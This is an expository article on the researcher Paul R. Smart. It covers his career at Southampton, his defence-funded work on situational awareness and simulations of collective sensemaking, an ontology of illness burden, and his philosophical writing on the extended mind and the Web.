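# Paul R. Smart: career and work, from defence computing at Southampton to the philosophy of extended cognition

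## Training, posts and present role

Paul R. Smart is a senior research fellow at the University of Southampton who works in computer science and writes mostly about the philosophy of mind. He trained as an experimental psychologist, spent nearly five years in industry as a knowledge engineer, and has been at Southampton since 2004 apart from a break of 21 months. His early publications there deal with software for military planners and analysts. Many of the later ones are about whether technology can form part of a person's mind, and since about 2017 he has also asked whether an AI system's own machinery can include things outside it.

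Smart's work has appeared in philosophy journals, including *Synthese*, *Metaphilosophy* and *Philosophical Psychology*. A computer scientist's view is useful to philosophers because whether a phone or a headset could be part of someone's mind depends partly on how the device works. In the abstract of a 2018 chapter, available on his page at PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Smart argues that newer digital technologies bring out issues that the field's "technologically low-grade examples" do not easily reveal.

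The best known of those examples is a paper notebook in *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 article by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the fact to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what biological memory does for her. He always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there. If the only difference is where the information is stored, they see no reason to limit the mind to what is inside the skull.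 Smart and Clowes write in *Building AGI One Word at a Time* (2026) that, on this view, notebooks and digital devices can be "quite literally, part of the machinery of the human mind". A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews includes a puzzle for this view from the philosophers Carter and Kallestrup. If Otto needs some independent assurance that his notebook is reliable, he cannot get it from the notebook, and his memory is too poor to supply it.

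Smart came to these questions from knowledge engineering, which involves drawing out what experts know and putting it in a form a computer can use. A knowledge engineer might ask a doctor how she tells one illness from another, then turn her answers into categories and rules. The result is often an ontology, which in computing means a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A plain taxonomy has only the subtype relation, but a fuller ontology adds others, such as part to whole, so that a search for records about the heart can also return a record that mentions only a valve. The word comes from philosophy, where ontology is the study of what exists. The two senses are closely related, because anyone who builds an ontology of medicine has to decide what sort of thing a pain is.

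### Degrees and posts

The fullest record of Smart's career is the profile he keeps on Ciência Vitae, the Portuguese registry of researchers' CVs, as it stood in November 2025. He took a first-class degree in psychology at the University of Nottingham. The profile gives 1 October 1994 as the start date for both this degree and his doctorate, which looks like an error. A Nottingham prize dated 1994 suggests that he had finished the degree by then.

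Smart studied for his doctorate in experimental psychology at the University of Sussex from 1994 to 1998, researching the role of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers, in feeding behaviour. He also lectured for most of a year at the Sussex Centre for Cultural Studies. From May to November 1999 he was a research assistant in the department of physiology, development and neuroscience at the University of Cambridge.

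Smart moved into computing in January 2000, when he joined Epistemics Ltd, a firm that sold knowledge engineering services. He worked there as a senior knowledge engineer until October 2004, building systems for companies and government bodies. While there, he also published with academics. The University of Southampton's list of his papers begins in 2002, with work on knowledge-based services for engineering that he wrote with Nigel Shadbolt and others. Shadbolt was later a frequent co-author on the military research.

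He moved to Southampton in November 2004 and stayed on the staff until the end of January 2018. He then worked for 21 months as a cognitive science consultant at Cognosys Ltd. During that time, the University of Oxford commissioned him to write about social media systems, and Southampton hired him for six months in 2019 to research China's policies on cyber governance. The publisher's biography for Shanahan and Smart's *Blade Runner 2049*, a collection of philosophical essays on the film, describes him in this period as a visiting research fellow at Southampton, a researcher in Lisbon and a freelance consultant. He rejoined the Southampton staff in November 2019.

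In November 2017, Smart became a visiting researcher in the faculty of social sciences and humanities at the New University of Lisbon. His profile now lists him as an "integrated researcher" there. He holds this research affiliation alongside his job at Southampton, and it gave him a philosophical audience. Between 2018 and 2020 he spoke several times at the university in Lisbon, on extended cognition and on theories of the brain as a prediction machine.

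### Who paid for the research

Smart's appointments at Southampton have been research posts, and the grants and contracts in his profile show a clear change of patron.

| Smart's dates on the project | Project | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | SEMIOTIKS and MIMEX (military information systems) | UK Ministry of Defence |
| 2009–2016 | International Technology Alliance | UK Ministry of Defence and US Army Research Laboratory |
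| 2010–2012 | IEXTREME | US Office of Naval Research |
| 2016–2018 | SOCIAM | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council |
| 2019–2022 | Cyberphysical Social Machines | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council |
| 2020–2021 | Risk Models of National Identity Systems | The Alan Turing Institute |
| 2021–2022 | PETRAS Data Sharing Foundation | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council |
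| From 2023 | MELD-B (early-onset multimorbidity) | National Institute for Health and Care Research |

The table probably understates how long Smart worked on defence. Southampton's publication list includes technical reports on military situational awareness from 2004 and 2005, before the first contract in the profile, and papers from 2007 onwards for the International Technology Alliance, a joint British and American research programme. Defence work therefore filled most of Smart's first eleven years at the university. All the funding listed from June 2016 onwards is civil.

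Smart's philosophical interests predate his move out of defence work. *The Extended Mind and Network-Enabled Cognition*, a 2008 report written with Shadbolt and others, dates from the middle of the defence period, as does his best-known early article on the Web and the mind, from 2012. After 2016, a project with a civil funder let him pursue philosophy as part of his job.

That project was SOCIAM, a study of "social machines". The University of Southampton's overview gives as examples Wikipedia and Galaxy Zoo, a site where volunteers classify galaxies. Computer scientists had usually separated the machine from the people who use it. The SOCIAM researchers proposed to treat the two together as one machine with human and digital parts. They wanted to know how such machines arise, how to make them accountable and how to design new ones, with trials in health, transport and policing. Smart was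 a post-doctoral researcher on the project. SOCIAM's staff page, *Dr. Paul Smart*, lists his work on the philosophy of social machines, "machine intelligence and extended cognition", theory and knowledge elicitation. The project's outputs include three of his articles in philosophy journals. Social machines raise the same question as the case of Otto, which is where to draw the boundary of a system and why.

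The follow-up, Cyberphysical Social Machines, extended the idea to systems that include physical devices. In 2021, while it was running, Smart published an article with Kieron O'Hara and Wendy Hall on a problem left over from the earlier work. Researchers used the term "social machine" freely but did not agree on what it meant. To address this, the three drew on the philosophy of mechanisms, the branch of philosophy of science that studies how parts and their activities together produce a phenomenon.

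The PETRAS data sharing project examined how to build trustworthy arrangements for sharing data from the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects and sensors with a network connection. The identity project examined the risks of the systems states use to establish who people are. The University of Southampton lists a report, a conference paper and a journal article from the identity project, all with Hall and Michael Boniface as co-authors. The article is again largely conceptual. Common theories treat a person or system as trustworthy to someone, in some area of activity. But many different groups have to rely on a national identity system, and Smart, Hall and Boniface point out that it is hard to see how a single system could be equally trustworthy to all of them.

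### The present post and the health research

Smart's profile listed him as a senior research fellow in November 2025. A journal manuscript accepted in February 2026 gives his address as the IT Innovation Centre, which is part of the University of Southampton's School of Electronics and Computer Science and does much of its work in joint projects with industry. In April 2024, his Southampton staff page also listed him in Digital Health and Biomedical Engineering, a group of engineers and computer scientists who look for new ways to diagnose and manage illness. The page listed 142 publications.

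MELD-B, the health project in the last row of the table, studied early-onset multimorbidity. Multimorbidity means having several long-term conditions at once, such as diabetes, heart disease and depression, and the project counted it as early-onset if it began by the age of 65. According to the IT Innovation Centre's *MELD B* page, the project planned to apply AI methods to health records and birth cohorts, which are studies that follow people from birth, to find points in early life when prevention might work. The centre led the work on getting access to the data, making datasets compatible and building an ontology. Smart dates his own part from January 2023 and still listed the project as ongoing in late 2025. It has since ended, and Stannard, Ziauddeen and colleagues (2026) give its dates as June 2022 to March 2026 in *Early‐Life Policies and the Prevention of Multiple Long‐Term Conditions*.

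A project on "burdensome" illness requires an account of what a burden is, and Smart worked on one with Boniface and Nic Fair. They presented a first version at a conference on biomedical ontologies in July 2024. *Applied Ontology* accepted their longer paper, *Understanding the burden of illness* (Smart, Fair and Boniface, 2026), on 16 February 2026, and it was still in press that April.

The paper starts with three ordinary cases. A hiker carries a heavy backpack, someone has promised to water a neighbour's plants, and someone else feels guilty about the past. Smart and colleagues argue that these burdens share a feature an ontology could record, because in each case a person has to take part in some process, even though the first burden looks like an object, the second like an obligation and the third like a process. If the plant-waterer hands the job to a reliable friend, the promise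 still stands but the burden has gone, which suggests that the burden came from the watering. The hiker could put the backpack down, but not realistically if it holds the food, and Smart and colleagues call such participation "effectively obligate". Many patients are likewise free to stop a treatment but have no realistic option except to continue.

Having to do something does not by itself make it a burden, since everyone has to eat and sleep, and few people call those burdens. The paper therefore adds a second condition, that the person would prefer not to take part. Burden is then obligatory participation in a non-preferred process. The paper calls this the Atlassian view, after Atlas, the Titan whom the gods condemned to hold up the sky. This view makes it simple to sort the kinds of burden in the medical literature by the kind of process. Pain and nausea belong to symptom burden, injecting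 insulin to treatment burden, and the journey to the clinic to travel burden.

The Biomedical Burden Ontology puts this into a form that software can use. If a patient scores 34 out of 40 on a questionnaire about the burden of treatment, the ontology represents the score as a measurement of a burden process and links it to the patient, the date and the questionnaire. A hospital that uses a different questionnaire can record its results using the same pattern. An extension to the ontology covers 178 indicators of burden that epidemiologists at Southampton had identified from the literature, 93 of them long-term conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Smart and colleagues matched 124 of the indicators to terms in existing medical ontologies, but had to add new classes by hand for the other 54.

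The paper also draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. In these terms, a burden disrupts a person's ability to fulfil "optimistic" predictions, roughly those in which life goes as the person would like. This part is more speculative than the backpack argument, and the definition of burden does not depend on it.

The paper leaves some conceptual questions open, including how burden differs from suffering and whether burden is always an experience, since people also speak of trees burdened with fruit. The practical question is whether the ontology helps anyone treat patients. BioPortal's *Biomedical Burden Ontology* (2025) entry, which names Smart as the contact, lists the September 2025 release as a beta version. The paper leaves it to future work to check with clinicians whether the indicators are adequate and the system is usable.

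## Research for military coalitions

Nigel Shadbolt wrote with Smart for 18 years, longer than anyone else on Smart's publication list. He was professor of computer science at Southampton when Smart joined the university, according to Smart's progress report *Knowledge-Intensive Fusion for Situational Awareness* (2004). Their first joint papers, from 2002 and 2003, cover the "grid", a way of pooling computers at different sites, and the use of recorded knowledge to combine separate online services into a working sequence.

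Their joint work over the next decade was mostly military. They then published two pieces on social machines in 2014 and a chapter on knowledge elicitation, Smart's original field, in 2015. Smart also lists a 2018 chapter on the World Wide Web for a handbook of applied epistemology, which applies theories of knowledge to practical matters. Their last joint piece is "The Eyes of God", a chapter in the 2020 *Blade Runner 2049* collection.

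### AKTiveSA

The first large system they built at Southampton was AKTiveSA, which was meant to improve "situation awareness", or knowing what is going on around you and what is likely to happen next. This is especially hard in what the military calls operations other than war, such as disaster relief. Commanders need to know about refugees, weather, blocked roads and the plans of aid agencies as well as enemy forces. Much of that information comes from civilian bodies, which keep it in their own formats and use their own terms.

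*AKTiveSA* (Smart, Russell and colleagues, 2007) presents a demonstrator that brings such information together for an imagined relief operation in Afghanistan. In the scenario, an earthquake has struck the Ghazni region and a dam has collapsed, while coalition forces are fighting the Taliban nearby. The team wrote the scenario's web pages, text reports and news feeds by hand, adapting most of them from real ones.

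To connect these sources, the team built ontologies of geography, transport, weather, humanitarian aid and military entities, among others. Military experts reviewed them on a website. With a shared set of categories, a computer can treat a road in a flood report and a road on a convoy's route as the same kind of thing, and search for both at once. The ontologies also controlled what appeared on screen. To draw a military unit on the map, the program looked up the unit's description, worked out its code in the standard American system of military symbols, and generated the symbol from that code.

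The user saw a three-dimensional globe with satellite images and could add layers, such as population density or the languages spoken in each area. A time control showed earlier or predicted events. Users could also set up "knowledge monitors", each of which sent an alert when all of its specified conditions were met. A relief officer might, for instance, ask for a warning if a refugee convoy came near a flooded road.

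In *Supporting Civil-Military Information Integration in Military Operations Other than War*, Smart, Russell and Shadbolt argue that the interface does some of the user's problem-solving. They call this "epistemic action", something a person does in the world to make a problem easier to think about, such as shuffling Scrabble tiles. Clark and Chalmers use the same term in *The Extended Mind*.

Smart, Russell and Shadbolt report no trial comparing people who used AKTiveSA with people who did not, so their account shows that its parts could work together but not whether it improved anyone's awareness. According to the journal article, applying logical rules to the data slowed the system down. The University of Southampton lists two of Smart's Ministry of Defence contracts, SEMIOTIKS and MIMEX, among the projects that drew on AKTiveSA's results.

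### The International Technology Alliance

While AKTiveSA was a British project about soldiers and civilians, the International Technology Alliance (ITA) dealt with soldiers from two countries. The UK Ministry of Defence and the US Army Research Laboratory set it up in May 2006. Nextgov's *IBM to lead U.S., U.K. military technology consortium* (2006) reported that IBM would lead 25 partners from government, industry and universities. Their subjects included wireless networks, security and processing sensor data. The research was meant to be basic science with a military purpose. The University of Southampton's *International Technology Alliance in Network and Information Sciences* page lists the goals as better decisions in coalition operations and the "rapid, secure formation of ad hoc teams".

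In March 2008, before his own ITA contract began, Smart wrote *ITA Demonstration Scenario* (Smart, 2008), a 47-page report describing a fictional coalition operation in which the partners could show their technology. Three collaborators from the programme co-wrote many of his papers.

Dave Braines worked with Smart on tools for handling shared data. One of them, NITELIGHT, let people build a database query as a diagram instead of writing it in a query language. Another gave a wiki an interface in controlled natural language, which is English restricted enough for a computer to interpret reliably. Braines also co-wrote "The Network-Extended Mind", a 2010 chapter that came out of this research.

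Winston Sieck worked on culture. British and American officers share a language and much of their training, so misunderstandings between them may be hard to spot. Preece and Sieck, in *The International Technology Alliance in Network and Information Sciences* (2007), wanted methods that could pick up "subtle differences between culturally similar national partners". Sieck, Smart and Louise Rasmussen compared what expert planners from different cultures think makes a good plan. Sieck, Smart and Shadbolt later wrote papers on extracting material from the Web for such comparisons.

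Smart and Katia Sycara, of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how coalition partners come to understand a situation in the same way. Their work led to a series of computer models of collective sensemaking, the process by which a group forms a shared interpretation of incomplete or conflicting information.

### Cats, birds and communication networks

In its framework for "network-centric operations", the US Department of Defense assumed that a better-connected force would be better at collective sensemaking (interpreting information as a group), and so make better decisions. In *A Constraint Satisfaction Model of Collective Sensemaking* (2012), Smart, Sycara and Klapiscak find this intuitively appealing but call for evidence. Experiments on real coalitions are hard to arrange, so they propose starting with simulated groups.

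*Studying the Impact of Minority Views in a Computational Model of Collective Sensemaking* (Smart, 2012) describes a simulation in which 20 agents decide whether an unseen animal is a cat or a bird. Each agent is a network of six units, which represent the beliefs "cat", "has fur", "meows", "bird", "has feathers" and "tweets". Links weighted 0.5 let compatible beliefs strengthen each other, while links weighted −0.5 let conflicting beliefs weaken each other. If an agent receives a hint of feathers, activation spreads to "bird" and "tweets", and "cat" declines. The agent then believes that the animal tweets, despite having no direct evidence of this. Researchers call such a model a constraint satisfaction network because it settles on the beliefs that best satisfy both the evidence and the agent's background knowledge.

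Each unit has one node for the belief and one against it, and the difference between the two gives the strength of the belief. On every cycle the program picks nodes at random and updates them. If *a* is a node's activation and *n* its net input, the rule is:

- when *n* is positive, new *a* = *a* + *n*(ceiling − *a*)
- when *n* is negative, new *a* = *a* + *n*(*a* − floor), where the floor is 0

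A node with an activation of 0.2 and a ceiling of 1 would rise to 0.28 if *n* were 0.1, and fall to 0.18 if *n* were −0.1. To find *n*, the program multiplies the activation of each linked node by the weight of its link and adds up the results. It then adds any input from other agents and halves the total. Agents influence each other belief by belief, so a strong "cat" belief in one agent feeds the "cat" node in each of its neighbours on the next cycle.

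Smart compared four communication networks, each with 20 agents. In the disconnected network, no agent could communicate. The random network had 26 two-way links in arbitrary places. The small-world network also had 26 links, with 20 forming a ring and six providing shortcuts across it. In the fully connected network, 190 links connected every agent to every other.

In each of three experiments, five agents received evidence that favoured a cat and the other 15 received evidence that favoured a bird. Smart ran 50 simulations of 20 cycles for each network. The totals in the table sum the initial evidence across all 20 agents.

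| Evidence for the 5 | Evidence for the 15 | Total, cat : bird | Fully connected network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur 0.1 | Feathers 0.1 | 0.5 : 1.5 | Bird, by the widest margin | Bird |
| Fur 0.2, feathers 0.1 | Fur 0.1, feathers 0.2 | 2.5 : 3.5 | Bird | Bird |
| Fur 0.5 | Feathers 0.1 | 2.5 : 1.5 | Cat | Bird |

When everyone's evidence was weak, the fully connected network reduced the minority's influence. When the minority had strong evidence, it was the only network in which the five minority agents won over the other 15. The network had a large effect in both of these experiments (F = 73.7 and F = 93.1, where F compares the variation between networks with the variation within them). It had a small effect in the second experiment (F = 4.8), where every agent had mixed evidence.

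Smart attributes this to how quickly information spreads. In a fully connected network, people with a weak minority view encounter the majority's opinion before their own view becomes established. Strong evidence also benefits, because it reaches everyone before weaker opposing evidence has built up. In the sparser networks, beliefs have more time to become fixed.

The totals in the table suggest a simpler explanation. In all three experiments, the fully connected group favoured whichever animal had more evidence overall, as if the agents had pooled what they knew. The networks are also hard to compare, because an agent adds up what its neighbours send. An agent with 19 neighbours therefore receives far more input than one with two or three, and receives it sooner. The random and small-world networks have the same number of links in different arrangements, and Smart found no significant difference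 between them in any experiment. The number of links may therefore matter more here than their arrangement.

The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the analysis treats each of the 4,000 agents in an experiment as a separate observation, although agents that communicate affect each other's beliefs. This matters most for the small effect in the second experiment. The simulation had no correct answer to whether the animal was a cat or a bird, so the results show whose view prevails but cannot show which network best finds the truth.

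A smaller simulation, reported in *A Computational Model of Collective Sensemaking* (2012), had a similar result. Smart gave four of its ten agents clear evidence of a cat and the other six ambiguous evidence that leaned towards a bird. On average, agents that could not communicate favoured the bird, but agents in every network with communication favoured the cat, by the widest margin in the fully connected network.

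Smart and Shadbolt (2012), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Team Sensemaking*, found a case where communication did harm. Four agents began by expecting to see a bird, though their combined evidence favoured a cat by 1.7 to 0.7. Without communication, two of them settled on the cat, one settled on the bird, and one could not decide. When all four communicated on every cycle, they quickly agreed that it was a bird. Agents that communicated only in the first five cycles also converged on the bird, but when they waited until cycle 16 to communicate, their beliefs stayed close to those of agents working alone. Smart and Shadbolt suggest that early communication leads agents to give too much weight to evidence that fits their existing views.

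The simulations are only weak evidence that a team of analysts should study the evidence separately before discussing it, because the agents have six beliefs each and trust each other equally. Smart and colleagues warn against applying such results to real coalitions before testing them on people. They see the model mainly as a cheap way to find out which human experiments are worth running.

Smart also worried that agents in this kind of research were too simple, since in many simulations an agent is just a single number. From 2013 he and his colleagues turned to ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, or general computer model of how human memory, perception and decision-making work together. In *Using ACT-R to Model Collective Sensemaking in Military Coalition Environments* (2013), Richardson, Smart and colleagues proposed it for simulations of groups. Smart and Sycara later used it to control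 virtual robots.

### Mandevillian intelligence

After the ITA ended, Smart returned to the relation between individual and group thinking, this time as a philosopher. In *Mandevillian Intelligence*, published in *Synthese*, Smart (2018) argues that people's cognitive failings can sometimes make a group more intelligent. The name comes from Bernard Mandeville, whose 1705 poem *The Grumbling Hive* describes a society that thrives on its members' vices.

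In a companion chapter, *Mandevillian Intelligence: From Individual Vice to Collective Virtue* (Smart, 2018), members' failings have to "play a positive functional role" in the group's success. This is a stronger claim than saying that groups can succeed despite their members' faults. Suppose a research team is about to abandon an idea after some poor early results, but one stubborn member keeps working on it. She may be judging the evidence badly, but if the idea turns out to be right, the team finds out only because of her. Smart concludes that in some situations it could help to exploit people's shortcomings, or even to accentuate them.

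The *Synthese* article draws on both computer simulations and studies of human groups. In some of this research, a tendency that made each member of a network less likely to answer a question correctly helped the network reach the right answer sooner. The cat-and-bird experiments with 20 agents did not test anything like this, because all the agents processed information in the same way and none was more biased than the rest. In the four-agent study, the agents' shared expectation seems to have made the group do worse. Smart claims only that failings sometimes help, so this result is compatible with his claim, but it is still difficult to say when they help.

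## From the Web to the extended mind

Smart began to turn to philosophy during his defence years. In *The Extended Mind and Network-Enabled Cognition* (2008), he and four colleagues proposed that the devices and information in a large network can sometimes be part of the physical basis of a person's mental states. None of the five worked in a philosophy department. Paula Engelbrecht was in Southampton's School of Psychology, Dave Braines was at IBM, and Shadbolt and James Hendler, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, were computer scientists.

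An obvious worry is that the idea counts too many things as part of the mind. Clark had already remarked that buying the Encyclopaedia Britannica and storing it in his garage would not make him know what was in it. Smart and colleagues likewise accept that owning a phone with Internet access does not make someone know what is on the Internet. They used the tests that Clark and Chalmers had set for Otto's notebook to decide which cases count. In March 2009 a similar group, with Mike Strub of the US Army Research Laboratory in place of Shadbolt, took a short paper on the subject to a Web Science conference in Athens. The table gives the verdicts that Smart, Engelbrecht and colleagues reached in *Cognitive Extension and the Web*.

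| Test | What it requires | Verdict on the Web of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The resource is reliably there and the person normally uses it | Passes, since phones are as portable as notebooks |
| Trust | The person accepts the information more or less automatically | Doubtful, since the Web gives people chances to deceive |
| Accessibility | The information is easy to get when the person needs it | Falls short, because of the devices and page formats |
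| Past endorsement | The person consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why it is there | Possible for material that users upload themselves |

They were unsure whether the last test was necessary, because people seem to pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Accessibility troubled them more. Clark gives the example of someone wearing a watch who, when asked whether she knows the time, will probably say yes and then look. Finding a fact on the Web in 2009 took much longer than glancing at a watch.

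Smart and colleagues also thought the Web was better suited to storing a person's beliefs than to taking part in her thinking. Shuffling Scrabble tiles helps because the player sees each new arrangement at once. If every move had to go to a distant server and back, shuffling would be too slow to help in the same way.

The longest of these early papers is *The Network-Extended Mind* (Smart, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2010), a chapter in a book about networks for military coalitions. Strub was again a co-author, along with Cheryl Giammanco from the same Army laboratory. Smart and his colleagues imagine a baseball fan who wears display glasses connected to her phone and controls them with signals from her muscles, eyes or brain. Baseball statistics are online in a form that software can search and combine, so she can get any of them the moment she wants it. They suggest that she might then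 know all the baseball facts on the Web, because people count as knowing facts they can easily call up, even when they aren't thinking about them.

The chapter adds a comparison with a refrigerator light, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone looks. Similarly, a fan who always finds the statistic she wants would come to feel that she had known it all along. But since the light is off when the door is shut, the comparison explains why the fan would feel that she knew the statistics without showing that she did.

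Smart and his co-authors were engineers as well as theorists, and they used the philosophers' tests as a rough design specification. If a device must be available, trusted and quick before it can extend a mind, then engineers should design devices with those properties.

### Why Web pages were a poor fit

In *The Web-Extended Mind* (2012), published in the philosophy journal *Metaphilosophy*, Smart argued that the existing Web might not be well suited to forming part of a mind, but that new interfaces and new ways of representing information could make it more suitable. *Cognition and the Web*, his paper from about 2010, gives the reasoning in detail.

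To find one fact in Wikipedia, a reader has to stop what she is doing, load an article, scroll through it and ignore nearly everything in it. Inga does none of this when she remembers where the museum is. Smart traced the problem to the page, a format the Web took over from print. He compared it to early writing, in which scribes ran words together because they thought of writing as a record of speech. Spaces and punctuation came later, and he expected the Web to move beyond the page in a similar way.

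One improvement would be linked data, a way of publishing separate items of information, each with its own Web address, along with the relations between them. A program could then fetch the museum's street without the rest of the article, combine it with the user's location and display an arrow. Smart thinks linked data offers more to human minds than Web pages do, which he notes is paradoxical because Web pages are meant for people and linked data is meant mainly for machines.

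Better data would achieve little if people still viewed it through an ordinary browser, so Smart also proposed a "Real World Web", in which information about a building or a person would appear when someone looked at them, usually without her having to ask. He mentions head-mounted displays and a contact lens with a tiny built-in display, which researchers at the University of Washington were developing. *Embodiment, Cognition and the World Wide Web* (Smart, 2013) adds Google's Project Glass and an umbrella that projects Web content onto the underside of its canopy, which the user controls by turning and dipping the handle. In 2021 and 2022 he returned to the idea in two papers on the Microsoft HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's surroundings. PhilPeople's summary of the later paper presents it as a "putative case" of extended cognition.

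Smart expected a Web-extended mind to depend on social habits as much as on the design of the technology. People need years of schooling before they can think with a pen, and writing depends on conventions that took a long time to settle.

Smart also drew on the history of writing to reply to Nicholas Carr, who argued in *The Shallows* (2010) that the Web was damaging people's ability to concentrate and think deeply. Smart found little direct evidence for this, though he reported an experiment in which readers learned less from texts with eight to twelve links per section than from texts with three to seven, and other studies in which people recalled more facts from text without embedded links. But tests of recall measure what people can do once the text is gone. Smart argued that if people can rely on having the Web, what they can do with it is part of their ability, just as nobody judges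 writers by what they can do without pen and paper.

That reply depends on the Web actually being available to her. In 2009 Smart and his colleagues had judged that the Web met the availability criterion because phones were so portable. In *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Smart (2017) noticed a difference that they had missed. The information itself has to be available, and carrying a device does not guarantee that. Otto's notebook contains the address he needs, but a phone with no signal may be almost useless to him.

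### Minds Online

By 2017 Smart was working with two philosophers, Robert Clowes of the New University of Lisbon and Richard Heersmink of Macquarie University in Sydney. Heersmink later moved to Tilburg University in the Netherlands.

In *Minds Online*, a review of more than 200 pages, Smart, Clowes and Heersmink (2017) aim to add philosophy and cognitive science to Web Science, which studies the Web as both a technology and a social phenomenon. A well-known diagram of the field shows it as a butterfly, with disciplines such as mathematics, law, sociology and biology on its wings. Hendler and others left out philosophy and cognitive science when they listed the relevant disciplines in 2008. Smart and his co-authors argue that public debates about fake news, or about how the Web affects people's thinking, need a better account of how the Web and the mind are related.

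Much of the review is organised by kinds of cognition. On an extended view, for example, the Web can be part of a person's mind, while on an embedded view the mind stays in the head but relies heavily on the Web. Sorting cognition this way requires an account of what it is, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two leading critics of the extended mind, hold that cognition involves "nonderived content", roughly meaning that does not depend on convention. Ink on paper has meaning only because people have agreed how to read it, so on this view Otto's notebook is not part of his thinking.

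Smart and colleagues define cognition more broadly, as whatever gives rise to intelligent behaviour, meaning behaviour that is flexible and suits the circumstances. This lets them discuss brains, phones and groups of people in the same terms. The definition is unlikely to persuade Adams and Aizawa, who could agree that the notebook helps Otto behave intelligently and still deny that it is part of his mind.

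In his 2017 article, Smart notes that Clowes judges such cases by whether the user has "epistemic possession" of the resource, while Heersmink assesses the connection between person and tool along several dimensions. Heersmink's approach makes it easier to say that a tool is partly integrated into someone's thinking, whereas the tests for Otto's notebook suggest a yes-or-no answer.

### Trusting the Web and checking it

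Linked data and smart glasses would make information easier to reach without ensuring that it was true. Heersmink had argued that people who search the Web need intellectual virtues, such as carefulness and open-mindedness. Smart replied in 2018 with "(Fake?) News Alert: Intellectual Virtues Required for Online Knowledge!".

Another philosopher, Lukas Schwengerer, then argued that Heersmink's advice conflicts with Clark and Chalmers's account of the extended mind. Otto counts as believing what is in his notebook partly because he accepts it without checking, whereas a careful Web user checks. So if people use the Web well, it seems not to be part of their minds. To solve this, Schwengerer treated the integration of person and tool as a matter of degree. Smart and Clowes answered him in 2021, in "Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge". The abstract on PhilPeople describes the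 problem as a "tension" for the idea that what a person knows can extend onto the Internet.

Smart had been aware of the difficulty from the beginning. In 2009, he and his colleagues pointed out that people often fail to scrutinise even what is in front of them. They miss large changes in a scene, and stage magicians exploit this. Someone who could be deceived online does not necessarily stop to check what she reads. This is surely right about many Web users. But although a person who believes whatever she reads may have extended beliefs, many of them will be false, and it is doubtful that the rest count as knowledge.

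In the 2008 paper, Smart and colleagues make the more promising suggestion that software should vet information before it reaches the user. If the software worked, she could accept the information without thinking, and it would still have been checked. She would need some reason to trust the software, though, which is much the same problem that Carter and Kallestrup raised about Otto and his notebook.

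The timing of the checking may also matter. Otto presumably thought about the museum's address when he wrote it down, so he does not have to think about it again when he reads it. A Web user could likewise examine a site carefully once and rely on it afterwards. That would work for a railway timetable or a trusted reference site, but less well for a search engine, which keeps sending her to pages she has never seen.

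Large language models make things harder still, because they compose a new answer each time. Margondai, Rader and colleagues raised the same conflict about them in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026). They cite Smart's work with Clowes and Clark on language models, but argue that people should not accept a model's output automatically, because models tend to be overconfident. They conclude that a well-used model "is consulted, not extended". They prefer the term "AI extenders", taken from Hernández-Orallo and Vold, which does not require automatic acceptance. Much of their evidence of overconfidence comes from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better, but the conflict remains as long as the answers are worth checking.

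### Noticing the tool

Clark describes some tools as "transparent in use". A practised writer, for instance, stops noticing her pen and attends to what she is writing. Some supporters of the extended mind hold that a tool must disappear from the user's attention in this way before it can be part of her mind. Smart, Clowes and Gloria Andrada, a philosopher in Lisbon, reject this requirement in "Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind" (2022). They also doubt that how a tool feels to its user can settle where the mind stops.

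The requirement looks too strict. Someone doing long multiplication on paper concentrates on the figures, carefully keeps the columns straight and notices if the pen runs dry, yet this is a standard example of extended cognition. Memory inside the head can be just as noticeable. A person struggling to recall a name is aware of the effort, but her memory still counts as part of her mind.

Smart's emphasis changed in the 2022 paper. In *Cognition and the Web*, he had given transparency as one reason people come to regard writing as part of their own abilities.

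### Mechanisms and dispositions

In *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, Smart (2022) looks to the philosophy of mechanisms, rather than to how a tool feels to use, to settle whether the tool is part of the mind. On this account, a mechanism is extended when some of the parts that produce a person's ability lie outside that person. Smart also applied the philosophy of mechanisms to social machines.

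He lists five problems that such an account has to solve:

- what makes the ability a cognitive one
- which objects are working parts of the mechanism
- why the ability belongs to the person
- whether the explanation is about the person or about the person and tool together
- what distinguishes an extended mechanism from an ordinary one

In *Extended X*, Smart (2024) builds on this with what he calls the dispositional hypothesis. A disposition is a tendency to do something in the right conditions, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. According to the hypothesis, extended cognition occurs when the mechanism behind a thing's disposition includes parts outside that thing.

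Smart thinks the same pattern can occur in processes that involve no thought. Digestion is a useful example, because even Adams and Aizawa seem to accept that it can extend beyond the body. Many spiders cover their prey in digestive fluid and suck up the result. The spider has the ability to digest a fly, but some of the digestion happens outside its body.

Otto's case has the same structure. He is disposed to go to 53rd Street when he wants to see the exhibition, and his notebook is part of the mechanism behind this disposition. Philosophers often distinguish the extended mind, which concerns states such as belief, from extended cognition, which concerns processes such as doing a sum. Smart hopes to cover both with one account, since a belief and an ability to do sums can both be understood as dispositions.

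The hypothesis helps with some of the five problems. It makes the person the owner of the disposition and makes her boundary the one a mechanism has to cross. But it does not specify which outside objects are parts of the mechanism. Otto also needs light to read, but few people would say that a lamp is part of his mind.

### The ethics of extended minds

If a phone can be part of someone's mind, secretly reading it or altering its contents looks more like an intrusion on the person than an offence against her property. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink discuss this in "The ethics of the extended mind", a 2024 chapter on mental privacy, manipulation and agency. They apply three general approaches to ethics to these issues, including consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties.

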